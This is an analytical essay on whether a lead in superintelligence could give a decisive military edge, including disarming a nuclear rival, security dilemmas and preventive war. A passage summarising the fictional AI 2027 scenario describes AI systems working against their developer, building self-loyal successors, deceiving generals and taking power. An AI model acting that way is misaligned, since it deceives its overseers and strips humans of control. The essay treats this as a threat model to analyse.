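Aschenbrenner's best historical evidence for a decisive advantage is the Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and was dug in, but the US-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. *Situational Awareness* reports that the coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the victory to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years in guided weapons, sensors, reconnaissance and early stealth aircraft. He thinks superintelligence could compress a century of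 military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years might be just as decisive.

At ten times the usual pace, two or three years of research would equal 20 or 30. But a six-month lead would equal only five years, much less than the coalition had.

Technology was also only part of the coalition's advantage. The coalition had more than five months to assemble its forces in Saudi Arabia almost undisturbed, and it bombed the Iraqis for over five weeks before the ground war began. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that advanced weapons were so effective because the Iraqis made serious mistakes, such as preparing their positions badly and failing to post proper sentries. American marines in much older tanks also broke through with few losses, which is hard to explain by technology alone. In Biddle's account, technology was still important because better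 weapons let the coalition punish those mistakes severely. His argument implies that the same weapons would achieve less against a competent army.

China would be a much harder opponent. It has long-range missiles that could hit American bases while forces were still arriving, and it could replace lost equipment from its own factories. Weisiger expects AI to widen the gap between advanced militaries and unprepared ones, but to give a smaller advantage over an advanced military that lacks AGI. CSIS's *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield* likewise expects future wars to look more like the war in Ukraine, where each side keeps adapting to the other, than like the Gulf War. That comparison assumes both sides adapt at roughly the same speed. If the leader's AI found a countermeasure in days and the follower's took months, the war could become very one-sided.

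By 1991, the coalition's crews had also trained with their weapons for years. The M1 tank entered service in 1980 and the F-117 stealth aircraft in 1983. A burst of AI research could produce designs decades ahead of China's, but the leader would still have to build the weapons in large numbers and learn to use them before China caught up. It might manage this with a lead of several years and fast-growing industry. If the lead were only six months, it would probably have to rely on hacking and better software for weapons it already owned.

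Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, so the coalition could destroy its army without putting American cities at risk.

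## Could superintelligence disarm a nuclear power?

Unlike Iraq in 1991, China has second-strike capability, meaning it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. Overcoming this capability is the hardest test of a decisive lead, because a state that keeps it can make conquest ruinous for the winner, however weak its army and economy have become.

In "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon writes that a war between great powers before nuclear weapons was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. Between nuclear powers, he writes, it is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win if it cares more about the prize, and few states care about anything more than their own survival. North Korea has 7% of the population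 of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

To disarm a nuclear rival, a leader would have to destroy its weapons, intercept them in flight or stop the order to fire. *Situational Awareness* claims that a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence would be enough to do this without significant casualties. *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (Winter-Levy and Lalwani, 2025, a version of their Foreign Affairs article) examines all three routes and concludes that deterrence will probably survive.

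### What an attacker would have to destroy

In 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, estimated that the United States had about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile, about 1,770 of them deployed, and that China had about 600 in all. The American figure is more certain because the US government disclosed a total of 3,748 for September 2023. China publishes no figures, so analysts count silos and launchers in satellite images and estimate how many warheads go with them. In a December 2025 report, the Pentagon put China's total in the low 600s at the end of 2024 and expected it to exceed 1,000 by 2030.

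The two countries also hide their weapons differently. The United States has 400 missiles in silos, 14 missile submarines and a force of bombers, and more than half of its deployed warheads are at sea. China has six missile submarines, more than 300 new silos and many road-mobile launchers. An attacker already knows where the silos are, so the main obstacles to a disarming strike are the submarines, the mobile launchers and the chance that the silo missiles will launch before the attack arrives. A breakthrough in finding submarines would hurt the United States most, while one in tracking mobile launchers would hurt China most.

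### Submarines and mobile launchers

Hendrycks and colleagues list a "transparent ocean" among the superweapons that AI might produce. The AI would combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and radar satellites, none of which alone can reliably find a submarine. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) suggests adding laser satellites, which he says could detect a submarine as deep as 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine.

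Seawater makes submarines hard to detect. It blocks radar almost completely, and although low-frequency sound travels a long way through it, the sound arrives distorted and mixed with other noise. Sam Winter-Levy told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide because neither crew has heard the other. Countermeasures against detection are also fairly cheap. A navy can play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker or keep its submarines in defended waters close to home. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that the United States and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior and Qinghai Lake, where no enemy navy could follow.

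Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for retaliation for at least another 20 years. However, from about the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. China's submarines face a similar geographic problem, since they must pass between islands to reach the open Pacific.

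Mobile launchers are probably more vulnerable. The United States collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and AI is good at finding patterns in that kind of data. Half an hour after a satellite locates it, a launcher that can drive at 40 km/h could be anywhere within 20 km, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. After five minutes, the area is only about 35 square kilometres, and an attacker could cover it with far fewer weapons. But a launcher that drives twice as fast has four times the area to hide in, and its crew can use tunnels, netting or decoys.

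According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, the RAND researcher Edward Geist thinks AI could be a "fog of war machine" that helps deterrence hold by making military deception more effective. Hendrycks and his co-authors use the same phrase for a possible superweapon. Both uses make sense, because deception could hide an attack as well as the launchers needed to retaliate. But a state that only wants to retaliate needs to hide just a few weapons, while the attacker has to find every hidden weapon at once.

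### Missile defence

Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness describes a future in which robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. As evidence that interception can work, he cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies stopped about 99% of some 300 weapons. But most of those were drones and cruise missiles, which are much slower than the missiles that would carry nuclear warheads between China and the United States. Those missiles fly at about 20 times the speed of sound, arrive within half an hour, and may be surrounded by decoys. An AI would need good data to learn to tell decoys from warheads, and a rival could spoil that data by staging misleading tests.

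Cost has always favoured the side firing the missiles. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. He expects AI to cut the cost of developing and building military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, but only for the country that leads in AI. He then imagines interceptors at $100,000 each, which would reverse the advantage but would require a hundredfold fall in cost. A tenfold fall would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile, and the rival could still add cheap decoys.

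Even a tenfold fall in costs looks optimistic on Pimpale's own figures. At the two American rocket companies whose accounts he gives, research and administration make up about 50% to 70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, the companies would also have to cut production spending by roughly 70% to 80%. Pimpale thinks much of that could go too, because a component's price often consists mostly of engineering and testing. A device that satellites use to work out their orientation can cost over $100,000 and contain parts worth a few thousand. Robot factories might cut costs further, but only after industry had grown enough to build them.

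A perfect missile shield would still leave other ways to deliver a nuclear bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to cross oceans, partly because it worries about American missile defences. Fearon adds that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities in advance, as criminals already smuggle drugs.

### Command systems

Interfering with command systems requires the least new hardware. If AI could hack the networks that warn of an attack and carry the order to retaliate, the attacker would not need to find every weapon immediately.

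A network this important is hard to disable all at once. The American one has more than 150 systems, and some bunkers in the United States, Russia and China are so deep in rock that they might survive a direct nuclear hit. If the defenders found hackers inside the network, they might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming. Fearon also expects the effects of a successful hack to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defenders restored contact.

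A state can also prepare for losing all contact with its nuclear forces. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister can tell the commander what to do if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter. Accounts of it vary, but in most of them, according to Horowitz (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Perimeter passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the general staff. Such arrangements cost little compared with new submarines, but they make an unauthorised or mistaken launch more likely.

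### The last launcher

An attacker can be extremely good at destroying launchers and still fail. Suppose the defender has 100 of them and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

or 37%. If the attacker's chance against each launcher rises to 99.9%, the chance of complete success is about 90%. To be 99% sure of destroying them all, it would need a 99.99% chance against each. The defender can also build more launchers. With 200 of them and a 99% chance against each, the attacker's chance of complete success falls from 37% to 13%.

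A shared weakness would change these numbers a lot. Suppose a cyberattack has a 90% chance of cutting off all 100 launchers from their commanders for good, and that if it fails, the attacker still has a 99% chance of destroying each one. The chance of no retaliation is then

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37 ≈ 0.94.

One failure in the defender's command system could help the attacker more than a tenfold cut in its miss rate. The defender therefore needs independent ways to send orders, or commanders who can act without them.

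The attacker's errors may also share a single cause. Suppose the attacker relies on one AI to identify all 100 launchers, and there is a 99% chance that it finds them all and a 1% chance that a new type of decoy fools it completely. The attacker still has a 99% chance against each launcher, and its chance of total success rises to 99%. But a failed attack is far worse for the attacker, because it leaves all 100 launchers, whereas independent errors would usually leave only a few.

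### Could superintelligence find another way?

Fearon grants that AI could make a first strike more effective against a force that stays as it is. But he expects the threatened state to respond, and he thinks greater intelligence would not solve some of the attacker's problems. An AI cannot locate a submarine that no sensor has picked up any trace of, and it cannot calculate a reliable chance of success for an operation with thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can test. Geist goes further and argues that combining all the necessary sensor data may be impossible for any computer. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far.

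Aschenbrenner suggests that superintelligence might find an entirely new method, such as deactivating nuclear weapons remotely, and Hendrycks and his co-authors allow for "unknown unknowns". Fearon objects that nobody can plan for an AI that is assumed to be able to do anything physics permits. If it could brainwash a country's leaders, for example, he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five most pressing problems. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to imagine. They write that people guessing how a superintelligence might disarm a nuclear power could be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

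Fearon's list of countermeasures can't prove that no method of disarming a nuclear power exists, but the reply to Fearon doesn't show that one is likely. Advocates of racing need such a method to be likely and to arrive before the rival can prepare. The main uncertainty is probably timing. Fearon's countermeasures work if a state can adopt them faster than the leader improves, but an intelligence explosion could make the leader improve faster than the state can adapt. Winter-Levy points out that a rival would notice thousands of new satellites or interceptors, but it might not notice that the leader had suddenly become much better at interpreting data it already collected. Such an improvement seems the most likely way for a lead of only a few months to threaten a nuclear force. It would threaten mobile launchers more than submarines, because satellites already monitor roads.

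### Confident enough to try

The leading country might be able to disarm its rival and still doubt that it could. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI knew for certain where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The president could not rehearse the attack. If there were a 10% chance that the AI's whole method was wrong, or that Chinese decoys had fooled it, the president could be at most 90% confident that the attack would work, however high a success rate the AI calculated.

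Ethics and politics restrain leaders too. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had the bomb. Pimpale thinks AI could weaken this restraint, because very accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads and kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. That estimate leaves out retaliation, which a president would worry about most.

How confident an attacker needs to be depends on what it counts as success. If an attack destroyed 90% of China's roughly 600 warheads, about 60 would be left. Most academic specialists regard that as a catastrophe. But American policy has long aimed to limit the damage from a nuclear war, and its supporters see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. Fearon thinks a planned first strike in peacetime is unlikely. He is more worried about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike,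 because a leader who already expects a nuclear war might attack just to reduce the number of warheads that hit their own country.

### Fear and quicker alert

The fear of losing its second-strike capability can change how a state behaves, even while that capability is intact. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that a rival's AI could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate if the AI could reliably locate submerged missile submarines. A government with that fear might put its weapons on quicker alert by keeping more launchers on the road, letting their crews fire without further orders, or adopting launch on warning, which means firing when sensors indicate an attack and before any warhead has landed.

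Each of these steps makes retaliation against a real attack more certain, but also raises the risk of a nuclear launch in response to a false alarm. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and reported a malfunction instead of an attack. He had minutes to decide, and would have had less time to question the warning if Soviet forces had been ready to launch automatically.

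Horowitz doubts that AI would make early warning faster without causing more mistakes, because there have been no large nuclear attacks to learn from and developers would have to train the system on simulations. If officers came to trust it too much, someone in Petrov's position might believe a false alarm. Horowitz expects states to take more of these risks the less confident they are in their second strike. He has little evidence to test this with, since militaries have barely begun to use modern AI in nuclear systems, but Perimeter is consistent with it.

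On that reasoning, it would be more dangerous to frighten the country that is behind in AI, especially if its arsenal were small. China has far fewer warheads than the United States and, according to several years of Pentagon reports, is moving part of its force towards launch on warning. Winter-Levy and Lalwani worry even more about India and Pakistan, which have fewer resources and less experience of managing nuclear weapons.

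### Winning without disarming

Deterrence protects a state's survival better than it protects its influence. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and almost 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet Washington still struggles to coerce either government. Winter-Levy infers that even enormous growth from AI would give the leading country limited power to coerce a nuclear rival on matters the rival cares about deeply. Fearon agrees, and says the same of superior conventional forces, except perhaps in fights over territory that the rival does not consider vital.

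However, few Chinese leaders would accept North Korea's position. If the American economy grew to ten times the size of China's while both arsenals stayed intact, American companies could take over China's export markets. The United States could also offer China's partners better terms, set the rules for new technologies and claim resources in space. China could threaten nuclear war over an invasion, but a threat to start one over lost customers or a satellite orbit would be hard to believe. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads, but they did not stop it from losing its allies and then breaking apart in 1991.

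The leading country could therefore gain a great deal without disarming its rival, though much less than complete dominance. It is harder to say whether it would get its way on Taiwan. Both governments might see the island as vital, so even a richer and better-armed United States could back down if China seemed more willing to risk a nuclear war over it.

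## Why would one side's approach to superintelligence set off a military build-up?

China could still threaten nuclear retaliation if the United States reached superintelligence first, but it couldn't be sure how long the threat would work. Its government would probably build up its military in case the threat stopped working. Washington would see the build-up without knowing what it was for, and would respond with its own. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make its rival less safe and provoke a response. It can happen even if neither side wants a war.

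Political scientist Sarah Kreps bases her account of the security dilemma on Robert Jervis's 1978 analysis. States that cannot tell a defensive measure from an offensive one assume the worst, and new technologies make the two harder to tell apart. She blames this kind of uncertainty for the repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union in Berlin, Korea and Cuba from 1945 to 1962.

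### Weapons that nobody can count

AI progress is harder to observe than missile silos, which satellites can photograph, because it consists mostly of data, private code and what happens inside computer clusters, and companies make most of it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who also contributed to the volume, is a little more hopeful about measuring it. Outsiders can estimate how much compute a country has because advanced chips come from a handful of suppliers and large data centres use a lot of power. But a company from one country may control a data centre in another, outsiders can't easily verify what the chips are doing, and better algorithms get more out of the same chips.

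A simple model, of a kind that the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson pioneered, shows how much miscounting could matter. Suppose each side wants 100 units of military strength for its own purposes, plus half a unit for every unit it believes its rival has. If both count correctly, each settles at the level x where

x = 100 + 0.5x,

which is 200. If each side thinks the other is 50% stronger than it is, the equation becomes x = 100 + 0.75x, and both end up with 400. If each thinks the other is twice as strong as it is, no level satisfies them and the build-up continues until somebody runs out of money. Robot factories would make that limit less of a restraint.

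Something like this happened in the late 1950s, when many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Spy satellites soon showed that it wasn't. Satellites couldn't show how advanced a rival's software is. But secrecy could also lead a government to underestimate its rival and build too little.

### A lead that expires

A leader in AI would be under pressure to use its lead before it disappeared. During an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months might be worth years of ordinary progress, but it might be worth nothing soon after progress stalled. A government that expected this would want to order factories and weapons early, perhaps before the AI meant to design the weapons was ready, because building takes longer than designing. It might sincerely see them as a precaution. But if the US were the leader, Beijing would have no good way to check its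 intentions, since a country planning an attack would also call its build-up a precaution.

The side that is behind would have reason to buy forces that work without advanced AI, such as more nuclear missiles, mobile launchers, submarines and large stocks of ammunition. China has the industry to do this quickly. But American officials could see the same purchases as preparations to invade Taiwan before the American lead took effect, which would give them a reason to build faster.

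Such forces take years to build, so a sensible follower would start long before anyone had superintelligence, based on a forecast. In the same volume, Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. Two governments that expected superintelligence in 2030 could arm against each other just as heavily if they were wrong.

### Faster weapons and fewer human decisions

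AI also changes how each side would want to run its forces. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the US Army's cyber command, said at an exercise that "speed wins, scale decides", according to DVIDS's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*. If a rival's software can find a target and attack it in seconds, a commander who insists on approving every response may lose. Each side could hand decisions to machines for fear that the other will, even if both would prefer to keep people in charge.

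Brundage worries that this could lead to a "flash war", in which automated systems react to each other and do serious harm before any leader understands what is happening. He compares it to the stock market's flash crash of 2010, when an automatic five-second trading halt in one important market helped prices recover. Nobody is in a position to impose a similar halt on two armed forces. Physical distance would slow the fighting, because most missiles and aircraft take minutes or hours to arrive. A flash war therefore seems most plausible in cyberspace, or between drones and ships already close together, as they might be around Taiwan.

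Hotlines may be too slow for such a conflict, and Brundage sees little public sign that governments have prepared anything faster. The nuclear hotline came only after the Cuban Missile Crisis showed the need for one. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons, but their agreement doesn't cover cyberattacks or drones.

### The build-up in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), is the most detailed published account of how this might unfold. It is a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, and it draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

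In the story, China is about six months behind in mid-2026 and has 12% of the world's AI compute. Its government starts merging the research of its AI companies and sends over 80% of its new chips to a guarded zone at a nuclear power station. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, a model that triples the speed of OpenBrain's work on algorithms. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, but they do little because China has cut the zone off from outside networks. Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan.

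By August, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic research 25 times faster and DeepCent's ten times faster. China is two months behind, which at the American pace equals about four years of ordinary progress in algorithms. The Pentagon draws up plans to attack Chinese data centres, hawks in Beijing urge action against Taiwan, and American diplomats rebuff Chinese interest in an arms control treaty.

Then OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company. The story splits at this point, where a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The main argument for doing so is that DeepCent is only two months behind.

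In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, and the successor persuades American generals that China is building terrifying weapons. China's AI tells Chinese generals the same about America. Both governments create special economic zones, where AI plans the factories and normal regulations don't apply. In 2029, the two AIs broker a peace deal that replaces them both with a jointly designed system, which secretly serves neither country.

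In the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain rebuilds from an older model so that people can read the AI's reasoning. The rebuild uses up the whole American lead. But the government has given OpenBrain other companies' data centres, so it has five times as much compute as DeepCent and slowly pulls ahead again. The president's AI adviser sets out three options, including a compromise with China, and the president chooses "We win, they lose". Both countries announce special economic zones in this ending too.

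| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| American lead in late 2027 | Two to three months | None |
| What the lead does | Discourages the committee from stopping | Pays for a safer AI |
| What keeps the US ahead | Faster research and more compute | Five times the compute |
| A million robots a month | By the end of 2028 | Projected for mid-2028 |
| Who holds power | AIs that no human controls | A committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials |

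*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* sums up the two outcomes as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

In both endings of AI 2027, the build-up starts when the two countries' AIs are closely matched. Neither government waits for a decisive lead, because each expects one to appear soon. This is the most useful idea in the story, and it's more plausible than some of the details, the weakest of which is probably the speed of the factories. In the slowdown ending, a tenth of America's car plants switch to making 100,000 robots a month, and output is meant to grow tenfold by the middle of the year. AI 2027 concedes that this would be faster than any past conversion, but argues that it's possible because AI would direct every worker and supplier. It also cites a claim about how quickly Elon Musk built a data centre, though it takes that claim with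 "a massive grain of salt".

A scenario isn't evidence that events will follow this course. Its authors chose to have China seek a treaty and the United States refuse, and different choices would have produced a different story. They also say they hope it doesn't come true.

They have also moved their forecasts later since publication. In 2025 they explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median estimates were somewhat later. That July they added about a year and a half to their median forecast for when an AI would outperform the best human programmers. In 2026 they published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for avoiding the race, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe as a plan rather than a prediction.

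The story's prediction of the gap between the US and China in 2026 was close. China was six to ten months behind on the hardest tests that year, and its measured share of compute in 2025 was 15%. The story also predicted that China would move almost half of its AI compute into a single national project by mid-2026, but outside researchers found no concerted move of that kind. The second prediction matters more for a military build-up, because a Chinese national project would be the clearest sign that Beijing believed it was in a race to superintelligence.

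### What officials chose when they played it out

RAND has asked people with policy experience to act out crises like these. RAND says its two-hour "Day After AGI" exercises simulate a meeting of the National Security Council's senior members, who must agree on advice to the president. According to Girven, who works on the series, RAND had run 52 exercises by the time of its first published report, using nine scenarios and about 1,400 player hours, or roughly 13 players per session.

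The first report, *Infinite Potential* by Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), covers six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading American company believed it had already reached AGI and wanted the government's help.

Many of the players' recommendations would have sped up American AI. They often favoured capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they discussed giving companies access to classified data. They also wanted the government to be able to check technical claims for itself, because they couldn't tell whether either the Chinese timetable or the American company's announcement was realistic.

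The players disagreed mainly about what AGI would be worth to whoever got it first. Those who expected a lasting first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. So the same intelligence report could lead to a build-up or to negotiations, depending on what the players already believed about AGI.

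Six short sessions, with about 80 players in total if they were of typical size, are weak evidence about real governments. All the players were playing Americans, so the exercise couldn't show how China would respond to an American build-up or whether a security dilemma would develop. The players also knew from the script that China was racing, whereas a real president would have to find out whether it was. Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness", and the exercises are better suited to that. For example, they can reveal that officials lack a way to verify a claim of AGI, but they can't show how often officials would make a particular choice.

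RAND's other scenarios include one called Cyber Surprise. Sunnylands (2026), which hosted a retreat with RAND in California in May 2026, reported that senior security officials from six federal agencies worked through a "cyber surprise" exercise there with congressional staff and leaders of AI companies. The retreat was about how to secure American leadership in AI, so it started from the premise of a competition, which limits what it can show about official opinion.

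### Would a faster race be safer?

Kreps argues that reaching AGI sooner could make war less likely. She thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when everyone knows something powerful is coming but nobody can tell how close a rival is. Shortening that period would leave fewer chances for a mistake. Once AGI existed, governments could use it to predict how a rival would interpret a blockade, or what damage sanctions would do at home. Each government would run its own system, but if they agreed on common assumptions and formats, their forecasts might converge even when their aims differed.

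Kreps's argument depends on moderate openness. Governments would need to see one another's test results and have some idea of the compute behind them. She acknowledges that a country that opened up while its rival stayed secret could lose out, and that China might see an advantage in secrecy.

Brundage thinks the danger comes from the speed itself. He writes that competition already leads companies to cut corners. Around 2023, developers sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically got only a few days to a few weeks to test one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. He expects governments to face the same pressure when their armed forces adopt AI. The United States and the Soviet Union had years to work out deterrence and get used to talking to each other,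 but AI could change the military balance in weeks or months.

Kreps and Brundage differ partly because they expect AI to advance at different speeds. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, so a faster route might still take more than a decade. Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people.

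Even with a shared timetable, it isn't obvious who is right. If progress became ten times faster, the ambiguous period would last a tenth as long, so the total danger would fall unless the danger in each month rose more than tenfold. The monthly danger could rise a lot, though nobody knows how to measure the increase. A spy agency that was unsure of a rival's position by three months would be unsure by the equivalent of two and a half years of progress at the old pace, and leaders would have much less time to check an alarming report before acting.

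Openness is probably the weaker part of Kreps's case. Fast, open development might well be safer than slow, secret development. But developers in a close race have good reasons to keep their best models in house, and governments to classify them, so a race is likely to be secret as well as fast.

### Is a build-up already under way?

The US armed forces were adopting AI quickly in 2026, but officials mostly gave ordinary reasons for it. A September 2025 exercise with about 15 chief executives led to the Army's Project ARIA, which is meant to supply AI models to front-line units and automate planning. After another exercise the following spring, on cyber defence, the Army planned to test "two potential units" of AI agent tools. An official told reporters that the Army couldn't wait through "long acquisition pipelines". Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026)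 links the urgency to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI that had made it easier to find flaws in software. Officials were worried about a wave of AI-driven cyberattacks, which does not require superintelligence.

The rules for autonomous weapons are changing too. The US government's Memorandum 11 gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive on autonomy in weapon systems and requires him to review it every year. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai interprets this as leaving room to adjust how much human oversight such weapons need. It also finds considerable continuity with the Biden administration's approach. That is a fairly calm reading, but it is little evidence of how China's generals see the change.

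Some members of Congress come closer to the argument about a decisive lead. After lawmakers played a war game about Taiwan, Representative Michael McCaul said that China was "three to five months behind us" and that this was "not very long", as Defense One (2026) reported. His estimate is shorter than the lag on the hardest general tests but close to the UK AI Security Institute's estimate for cyber skills. But his concern was hacking, and the damage Anthropic's Mythos model could do in the wrong hands. Outside advisers, such as Mitre in his testimony to senators, have made more of the explicit case about AGI.

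*My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an essay by one of the scenario's co-authors, predicted that AI would master cyberwarfare before biological weapons, and that its mastery of cyberwarfare would bring intense pressure for government to step in. If that pattern continues, a succession of specific threats could draw governments into a race without their ever deciding to pursue superintelligence.

China's interest in drone swarms and its growing nuclear arsenal are not good evidence that it is responding to superintelligence. Analysts found its new missile silos in satellite images in 2021, before ChatGPT existed and before most governments paid attention to AGI. In public, Chinese leaders talk more about restraint. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Premier Li Qiang calling in July 2025 for a global framework to govern AI "as soon as possible". But speeches at international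 conferences are weak evidence of military plans.

Ordinary rivalry, above all over Taiwan, explains both countries' military programmes at least as well as superintelligence does. But a country hedging against superintelligence would buy many of the same missiles, submarines and drones, so neither government could easily tell whether the other's reasons for buying them had changed.

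## Would either side attack before the lead became decisive?

A government that fears falling too far behind can attack while it still has a good chance of success. Political scientists call this a preventive attack if the aim is to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, and a pre-emptive one if the rival seems about to strike. A preventive attack on an AI project could range from secretly corrupting a training run to bombing data centres.

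### Why a promise may not be enough

Wars destroy things that both sides value, so two governments that can foresee how a war would end should both do better by making a deal. In a 1995 article, James Fearon explained that a shift in power can rule out such a deal, because the state that is becoming stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength.

Suppose that the United States and China are dividing benefits worth 100 a year for ten years. Whoever wins a war takes all the benefits that are left, and the war costs each side 100. China has a 50% chance of winning now, but only a 10% chance from next year, when the United States will have superintelligence. If China fights now, it can expect

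0.5 × 1,000 − 100 = 400.

If China waits, the United States can offer it at most all of this year's benefits, worth 100. Next year China would expect 0.1 × 900 − 100 = −10 from a war, so it would not fight, and the United States could stop giving it anything. A promise of 45 a year for ten years would leave both countries better off than a war would, but the United States would have no reason to keep that promise after the first year.

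*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) applies the same reasoning to superintelligence, saying that American assurances of peaceful use would not reassure Russia. Even a sincere promise might not help, because a later president could break it. But the example leaves out nuclear weapons. If China could still retaliate after the shift, the United States would have to keep offering it something, and China would have less reason to fight early.

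### What a government would weigh

In the working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine how likely a preventive attack is. They write about AGI and take no position on whether it is coming. Clark (2025) quotes their framework's four variables in *Import AI 430*.

Whether the government that is behind attacks depends partly on how large, quick and lasting it expects the shift in power to be. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, that government can hope to catch up. It has more reason to attack if it expects AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages within months, and expects the first country to build AGI to keep them.

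The second variable is how well an attack would work. Destroying a data centre achieves little if the rival can move its work to another one the next day. The chance of success also depends on which method a government chooses, such as hacking, cutting off supplies or bombing.

The third factor is what the government would lose by attacking, including the forces it used and the damage from retaliation. The fourth is whether it thinks conflict is inevitable anyway, either as a later war or as demands from a rival that has grown stronger. Britain let the United States overtake it around 1900 without a fight, partly because few British leaders expected the Americans to use their new strength to threaten Britain's survival. They worried much more about Germany.

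Any one of the four can rule out an attack. For example, a government terrified of its rival's AI still has no reason to attack if the attack cannot work.

Burdette and Demelash apply the framework to three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Both conclusions also appear in the abstract of a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The side that is behind has more to fear, but if it attacked before AGI existed, it would be starting a war on the basis of a forecast. A leader that already had AGI would know what it was worth. The leader might also have better tools for sabotage and could expect weaker retaliation.

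Whether either side attacks depends largely on how powerful its leaders believe AI might become. Clark asks whether it is better to tell policymakers about this possibility, or to say little and hope the technology turns out to be stabilising. He infers that leaders who take the possibility seriously, whom he calls "AGI-pilled", would be more likely to attack. The American players in RAND's Two Moonshots exercises split along similar lines. But saying little is also dangerous, because a government that learned about the stakes only in the last few weeks of a race would have no time to consider anything except force.

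### When would an attack pay?

The framework can be turned into a simple condition. Let p be the chance that the rival's project will lead to dominance if nobody interferes, s the chance that an attack would stop it, L the loss from being dominated, and C the cost of the war that the attack would start. Attacking is better than doing nothing only if

p × s × L > C.

If p is 10% and s is 30%, attacking makes sense only if the harm from war is less than 3% of the loss from being dominated. The table shows this limit for other values of p and s.

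| Chance that the project leads to dominance | Chance that the attack stops it | Highest cost worth paying, as a share of L |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 3% |
| 10% | 80% | 8% |
| 90% | 30% | 27% |
| 90% | 80% | 72% |

Most of the expected harm from a war between nuclear powers comes from the risk that it becomes nuclear. If a government thinks a nuclear war would be as bad as being dominated, and ignores every other harm, the last column gives the highest chance of nuclear war that it should accept. On these assumptions, a 5% chance would be too high for a government with the beliefs in the first row, but one with the beliefs in the last row should attack even if it thought nuclear war more likely than not. Nobody knows the true values, so two sensible advisers could recommend opposite policies.

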